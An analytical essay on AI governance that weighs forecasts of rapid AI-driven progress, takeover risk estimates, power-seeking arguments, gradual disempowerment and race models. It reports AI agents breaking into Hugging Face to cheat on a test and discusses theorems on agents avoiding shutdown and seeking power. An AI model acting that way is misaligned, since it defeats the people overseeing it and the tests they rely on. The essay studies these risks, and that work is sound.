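The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and for most of its history it concentrated on mathematical research. In January 2024 it published a strategy update that made policy its first priority, communications its second and research its third. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans.

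Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, also gives priority to politics in a widely discussed essay of July 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Unlike the Institute, which does so because the technical problem looks too hard, Segerie does so because much of the immediate problem looks easy. Segerie grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but argues that for present and near-future systems the field already has a long list of useful measures that companies and governments do not apply. For example, DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, is still not mandatory. Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that some 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem of misaligned AI if companies took them.

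Segerie also cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that scores companies on how they manage risk. The highest-scoring company, Anthropic, gets 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would get 59%. Adopting existing practices would therefore be a large improvement but would still leave companies well short of full marks. The ratings don't establish whether better methods or more willingness from companies would close the rest of the gap.

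Segerie attributes the lack of action to how few policymakers have seriously considered the danger. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, and Segerie counts roughly three who accept some personal disadvantage to push for safety. The number who have discussed these risks has been doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, it would reach around 180 a year later, so lack of awareness may soon be less of an obstacle. The essay's figure from a United Nations consultation on AI is weaker. Only one of 1,534 submissions contained the word "takeover", but a reader who had an AI model check every submission found that 7% raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that the search had been too narrow, but maintained that under 1% discussed extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

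The essay criticises research of all kinds, including papers on AI policy, and calls for more advocacy, so it does not exactly set governance against technical work. A reader who accepts its whole argument could conclude that even a governance institute should hire fewer researchers.

The most specific estimate of how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives tentative odds of a takeover under different levels of effort. Under Plan D, which Segerie considers close to the present situation, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures, and the risk is about 45%. Under Plan A, a strong and enforced international agreement slows development, and the risk is about 7%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore remove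 84% of the risk. In a comment on Segerie's essay, Greenblatt has since said that the reduction would be significantly smaller and would depend heavily on how well governments carried out the plan. Segerie reads Greenblatt's newer figures as a fall from 45% to 19%, which would remove 58% of the risk, but the two sets of figures use different definitions and are not strictly comparable.

These figures are one researcher's judgements, and even if they are right, they do not measure the effect of governance alone. Plan A lowers the risk partly because a slowdown gives technical researchers time to develop safety methods and companies time to apply them, so part of the 38-point reduction comes from technical work. Greenblatt also puts the risk at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone at the companies is trying to reduce it. On the original figures, going from almost nobody to ten people in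 each company lowers the risk by 30 points, nearly as much as going from there to a global agreement. Greenblatt advised concentrating on Plan D and the slightly better Plan C, where the actions of company staff and leaders matter most.

The main reason to keep funding research, as Segerie concedes, is that it finds unknown dangers. A list of 40 measures covers only the problems people knew about when it was written. One reader of the essay pointed out that systems that keep learning after release might make many of today's tests useless. Segerie agreed that they probably would, but said companies should apply the existing measures anyway, because incident reports and outside testing are how people would find out that the measures had stopped working. This is a good argument for applying them, but it assumes that someone will have better measures ready.

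Segerie also expects the balance to shift further towards politics, because AI will speed up technical research much more than agreement between people. There is some evidence for the claim about research. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, although AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. But that finding is about how fast Anthropic builds more capable models, and safety research would have to accelerate at least as much to keep up.

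## Whether AI will change the world enough to matter this much

If AI is speeding up the development of better AI, as METR found at Anthropic, it might do the same for other research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. That would more than satisfy the first premise of the case for AI governance, that AI will be among the most impactful developments of the coming decades. But the premise would also be true if AI mattered about as much as electricity did, as some of the forecast's best-known critics expect.

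### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times faster. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day. The danger is that events would speed up while people and institutions still needed as long as before to think, negotiate and learn from mistakes.

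The argument begins by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, for example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Multiplying 2.5 by 10 gives 25, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year, which is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

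Even fast growth in AI research effort adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. It starts to matter at what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, when AI systems can together do almost all the mental work of research and contribute about as much as human researchers. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. After that, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort.

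Progress rises more slowly than effort, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and get in each other's way when many work at once. Using an economic model with both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which are harder to speed up than thinking. The requirement is then a 10,000-fold increase, or about 2.5-fold a year. Their two scenarios for the decade after parity both exceed it:

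| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| Total increase over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative scenario assumes that training runs can't get any larger and that there is no software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms so fast that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. It still gives a thousand times more effort than required. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a software feedback loop is about as likely as not, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

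The margin is large enough that the growth rates could be badly wrong without changing the result. The result depends most on the assumption of parity. Suppose AI could do 90% of research tasks instantly and for free, but people still had to do the other 10%. If every researcher moved to the remaining tasks, research would go at most ten times faster, just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, and more chips would not raise that limit. If AI could do only half the tasks, research would at most double in speed. Diminishing returns would lower both figures.

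The tenfold allowance for experiments is also a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could design much better experiments and get more out of old data, and that fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in drug development. But if most of the century's progress were in mathematics, governments might not face anything like the atomic bomb or the contraceptive pill, and much of the reason for preparing would disappear.

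### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new method has little effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work.

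Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results were partly based on finding cases that doctors already knew about. People can also adopt a technology quickly but use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

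In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A laboratory breakthrough is therefore no evidence against their view, which is hard to test except by watching how fast organisations change. They also make some predictions that are easier to disprove, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

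MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly forecasting discoveries, while Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting how discoveries spread, so both could be largely right. AI might find a century's worth of new drugs that hospitals then take decades to adopt. But a weapon doesn't have to spread through the economy to change the world. The first atomic test came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and only one government had to adopt the result. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophe.

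### The evidence from late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks the share of the company's research that AI does. The main result, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, is that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

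In a post that month, Narayanan replied that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. If so, people would remain the bottleneck in research, as in the 90% example above.

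METR's study of Anthropic is stronger evidence of acceleration because it measured how fast the models improved. Since October 2025, their scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight, and even if individual employees did speed up by a much smaller amount, the company as a whole could speed up by considerably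 less.

People disagree about what comes next. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully designs its own successors is less than a year away. Before METR's report came out, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A single year of doubled speed could be either part of a lasting acceleration or a one-off gain from better tools.

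The clearest successes have been in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted that fields like mathematics, which need no laboratory, would speed up most. A computer can also check every step of a proof, which isn't true of most research.

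Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. These weaknesses are in the kind of work that Narayanan expects people to keep, and they suggest that publicly available models had not reached parity with human workers.

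Economic statistics show little sign of a transformation either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it is only weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose forecast of a century of progress in a decade begins only once AI reaches parity with human researchers. AI is clearly producing important discoveries and probably speeding up its own development, but it has not yet made the economy much more productive.

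### What each view asks of governance

MacAskill and Moorhouse want institutions to prepare before parity, because there may be too little time afterwards. They propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties so that no small group can use it to take power. They also recommend developing AI tools that help officials make decisions, removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, and starting to design laws on property in space and the rights of digital beings.

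Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at limiting harm when something goes wrong. Many of their measures would help however AI develops. These include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and research on how criminals actually use AI. They would put most defences outside the models. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch suspicious messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

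They oppose most attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI, including licences to build it, export controls, and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that such rules become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they concentrate the market, so a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it. They admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely and close would find this approach too slow, since a government cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

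The two programmes otherwise have a lot in common. Both aim to prevent concentrated power and to make governments more competent. Narayanan has since moved a little closer to those who worry about an intelligence explosion. He argues in the September post that a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human involvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. AI governance is important even on the normal-technology view, though more of the work would concern how hospitals, banks and employers use AI.

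### Whether AI would seek power

The century-in-a-decade argument does not show that AI would turn against people. The leading argument that it would is the argument from power-seeking, which the philosopher David Thorstad criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad uses Joe Carlsmith's version, which is a set of predictions about the years up to 2070. Building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and there will be strong incentives to do it. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, which will be an existential catastrophe.

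Support for the middle steps usually comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that power serves almost any goal. Thorstad points out that the argument needs more than this. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument works only if a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

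A common argument for worrying about advanced AI is that training often instils the wrong goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they grow into indifference to the fate of humanity, since many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

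Another defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power of a state *s*, roughly, as how well an agent can expect to do from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the value of the best plan starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the rewards that the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and choose between two other states, and the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so staying on is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues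 conjecture that capable agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity, and an agent could preserve its options in order to help people. Second, the result depends on how one describes shutdown. If engineers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same theorem would imply that most agents prefer to go there. Either that is true, and the danger is easy to remove, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Third, training does not choose goals at random, just as the number of crimes a person could commit does not make them likely to commit one.

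These objections seriously weaken the theorem as evidence about real AI systems, but they are less effective against the informal argument. The best reply is that a system can understand morality without acting on it, and that what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what an agent will do after heavy training to succeed at tasks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test could probably have explained why breaking in was wrong. Thorstad can correctly answer that cheating on a test is still very far from seeking control of humanity. But Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems would seek power, so the danger could remain even if most AI systems were harmless. It would then depend more on whether people, helped by the harmless systems, could stop the others.

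Thorstad's paper also shows at most that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, not that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until they made better measurements. This is a good reason to fund research, but it is a reason to delay action only if research is likely to settle the matter before the danger arrives.

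How much these doubts matter for AI governance depends on which risks one has in mind. If they led someone to lower Ord's estimate for unaligned AI from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the risk would be smaller than his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, though still ten times his figure for nuclear war. A donor whose only concern about AI was takeover might well fund work on pandemics instead. But takeover is only one of the challenges on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, and Thorstad's objections give no reason to think the misuse of obedient AI is less likely.

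## Harms that arise from competition and social structure

Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's objections to the argument from power-seeking may still worry about what competing companies and governments would do with obedient AI systems. Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives on AI, only one of which centres on a machine that might take control.

The superintelligence perspective focuses on one or a few superintelligent agents, and is most useful if AI improves very suddenly. The ecology perspective considers many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, which together can do things that people could not. Eric Drexler, for instance, expects many narrow services, each better than people at one kind of task. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, machine workers displace people from the economy and earn barely enough to keep running, although no single machine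 takes over. The general purpose technology perspective compares AI to steam power, electricity or computers, which changed economies, armies and governments through many ordinary uses. For example, facial recognition software can make repression cheaper even if it is not very clever.

If the main danger is a superintelligence, the priority is the few groups most likely to build one. A donor might pay for safety experts to work with them, or help them develop a more cautious culture. From the other two perspectives, the danger may be just as great, but it is spread over many more scenarios, and existing institutions have more influence on the outcome. Competition authorities, defence ministries and labour ministries also matter, and the field needs people who understand them. Dafoe wants the field to have close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking. Dafoe admits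 that this breadth makes priorities harder to set, because a funder who takes nearly every area seriously has many more options to compare.

The perspectives are compatible. Even a superintelligence would appear in a world whose politics and economy ordinary AI had already changed.

### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most analysts divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when a swindler fakes a voice on the telephone. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies at that step, such as punishing the swindler or training engineers better.

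Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. A danger has structural causes if it would be much the same even if a single person had behaved differently. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

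Dafoe's example is the combustion engine. A driver who deliberately runs someone over misuses a car, and a car whose brakes fail causes an accident, but climate change is neither misuse nor accident. Hundreds of millions of drivers contribute to it without meaning to, and no one of them could noticeably change the climate by giving up driving. The example also shows a weakness of the test, because whether a risk counts as structural depends partly on whose behaviour one imagines changing. A large government, unlike a single driver, can reduce emissions by taxing fuel.

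Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example is a crash in early 2018, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

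The crash was an accident, but better vision software would not have prevented it. One stubborn engineer might have stopped it, so it was not purely structural either. But while the pressure lasted, the same team or a rival's would probably have taken some other risk. A law requiring every company to leave the brake on would have removed much of the pressure, because no company would have looked worse for obeying. Legislatures and courts can impose such rules within a country, but no authority can impose them between countries.

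Negligence is hard to place in this scheme. In the comments on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader puts it between accident and misuse. Another, the safety researcher Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A negligent company could use the word as an excuse, which is a good reason to be careful with it. Most serious harms have several kinds of cause, so the categories are more useful for finding the causes of one harm than for sorting harms into groups.

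### From better sensors to weaker nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. States protect this second-strike capability by hiding some of their weapons, for instance in submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and later Clarke and Whittlestone in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), describe how AI could weaken this capability.

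As AI gets better at combining satellite images, undersea sensor readings and other data to find hidden weapons, a state that learns of this begins to doubt that its own weapons would survive an attack. Even if nobody has found them, this doubt gives the state a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses the weapons, although it only wants to defend itself. Its rival can foresee this, and so has a reason to attack sooner.

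Faster decisions make the situation worse. If an automated system wrongly warns of an imminent attack, officials may have too little time to discover the mistake. Clarke and Whittlestone also imagine border patrol systems accidentally firing on each other, after which the fighting escalates. But a nuclear war that began through fear of better sensors need not involve any AI weapons.

Governments may automate despite knowing these dangers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Governments could all sincerely take this position and still end up with such weapons if each suspected the others of building them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that military leaders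 may think it irresponsible to refuse a superior system, and that human oversight becomes impractical as AI makes operations more complex and opaque.

The first link is probably the weakest, because an attacker would have to find nearly all of the hidden weapons. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival has an 80% chance of tracking each one, independently of the others. The chance of tracking all ten is only 11%. If better sensors raise the chance for each submarine to 95%, the chance of tracking all ten rises to 60%, but few governments would start a nuclear war with a 40% chance that at least one submarine could retaliate. Still, the defender may become frightened long before the attacker is confident of finding every submarine, and one breakthrough could expose them all at once. Decoys and quieter submarines could restore some security.

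Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. Clarke and Whittlestone also describe ways AI could help states cooperate, such as better translation and methods that reward sharing information truthfully. The case for working on the problem is that hardly any technical safety research would solve it, because the sensors would be working as their designers intended.

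### From automated labour to weaker citizens

The other pathway starts in the labour market. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot function without people. AI could remove that dependence, through roughly these steps:

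1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, and companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't.
2. Income moves from wages to profits. Strikes lose their force, because employers no longer need the strikers.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies, and have less reason to educate their citizens or help them to be productive.
4. Police forces and armies automate. A government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance lets it stop protests before they start.
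5. Elections continue, but it costs a government little to ignore what voters want or to take away their rights.

Nobody has to plan any of this, and each AI system could be doing what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues support the third step with the work of Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. They also cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. But such states differ a lot. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive a loss of dependence. However, Norway still relies on its people for work and taxes, so it has not been through the whole sequence.

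The evidence on wages is mixed. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the share of US income that goes to workers fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Kulveit and colleagues use other data, in which the share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. *Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as the workers' share fell. Higher wages would improve workers' living standards but would not protect their bargaining power. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task, so workers might feel no need to act until they had lost most of their leverage.

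Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the owners of AI and giving everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. If a government stopped the payments, people who lived on them would have nothing to fall back on, because they could not earn a replacement income by working.

The leading objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that power would become concentrated among some people, not lost by everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, and each owner's AI can invest it as skilfully as anyone else's. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach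 an agreement. The post therefore argues that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a small elite in power. Its guess is that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and that people can lose real control while keeping formal power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, while ministers merely approve its decisions. One of his co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving their AI unconstrained afterwards, and that each leader who accepted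 would put pressure on the others to do the same.

One reader objected to the example of the king because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost the throne when he defied Parliament. The objection is fairly convincing about the last few owners, who would have the means and a strong motive to stay in control, but it is much less comforting for everyone else. The post accepts that people would stop earning wages and that states would have less reason to look after them, which is the loss of bargaining power that the five steps describe.

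Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who think a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organise before it does. Such resistance is plausible and makes a smooth decline less likely. But its timing is very important, because organised workers are strongest while employers, tax offices and armies still need them.

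### The race to build AI first

Both pathways depend on competition that makes people accept risks they would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

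A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions, so when µ is small, a team can greatly improve its position by skipping them.

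Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival with the same safety level win, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

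*s* = µ / (*en*)

and the probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety and the probability is 0.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s*(*x*) = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Weak teams take the largest risks. The probability of disaster is

1 − *n*µ / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ < *en* − *e* + 1

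(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. By staying behind it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

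*s* = Δ / *e*

or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*. The probability of disaster is

1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*

1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1. If they know nothing, each chooses a safety of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows its own capability, it chooses half of that as its safety. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap, which also averages 1/3, and the chance is again 67%. The equations give these results for two teams in this case and two others:

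| Chance of disaster | *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The race is safer when the teams are less hostile or gain less by cutting corners. Surprisingly, it is more dangerous when teams know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows nothing about its strength chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the second column of figures and less dangerous in the third, so which is worse depends on the other conditions.

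Adding teams can either raise or lower the chance of disaster. With *e* = 1, µ = 2 and no knowledge, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%. With *e* = 0.5, µ = 6 and private knowledge, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of µ or *e* for the United States and China. The model is more useful for showing what might help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of teams. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify.

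### What later models change

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows a team that is slightly ahead to lose. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except when small leads are highly decisive. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close cut their precautions drastically, but the first effect is usually stronger. The warning against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore a weak argument against publishing how capable each company's systems are.

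In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe consider states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that a close race can be more or less dangerous than one with a clear leader. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is not far behind, it deploys early, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. A government that tries to slow a bitter rival might therefore do the most harm if it only partly succeeds, leaving the rival behind but still close enough to deploy early.

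*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 2% risk of disaster or a more powerful version with a 20% risk, and chooses the cautious one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version to 10%. If the state switches as a result, its risk rises from 2% to 10%. This effect, called risk compensation, applies when competitors are avoiding the most dangerous versions. If they were already using them, the same research would have halved the risk.

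States may be able to escape a race without trusting each other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping to it. It resembles the nuclear bargain, in which most states gave up weapons and gained help with civilian nuclear power.

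### Value erosion

Dafoe argues that competition can lead to sacrifices in anything people care about, not only safety. If protecting privacy, equality or leisure makes a company or country less competitive, strong competition pushes it to protect them less. Dafoe calls this value erosion. In the long run, the companies, countries or AI systems that remain could be those that gave up the most, and their bad values might become permanent.

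The race model probably understates this problem. A team in the model has a selfish reason to be careful, because it gets nothing if its AI fails. Without that reason, it would take no precautions. A company that sells its customers' private data has less of a selfish reason to be careful, because most of the harm falls on other people.

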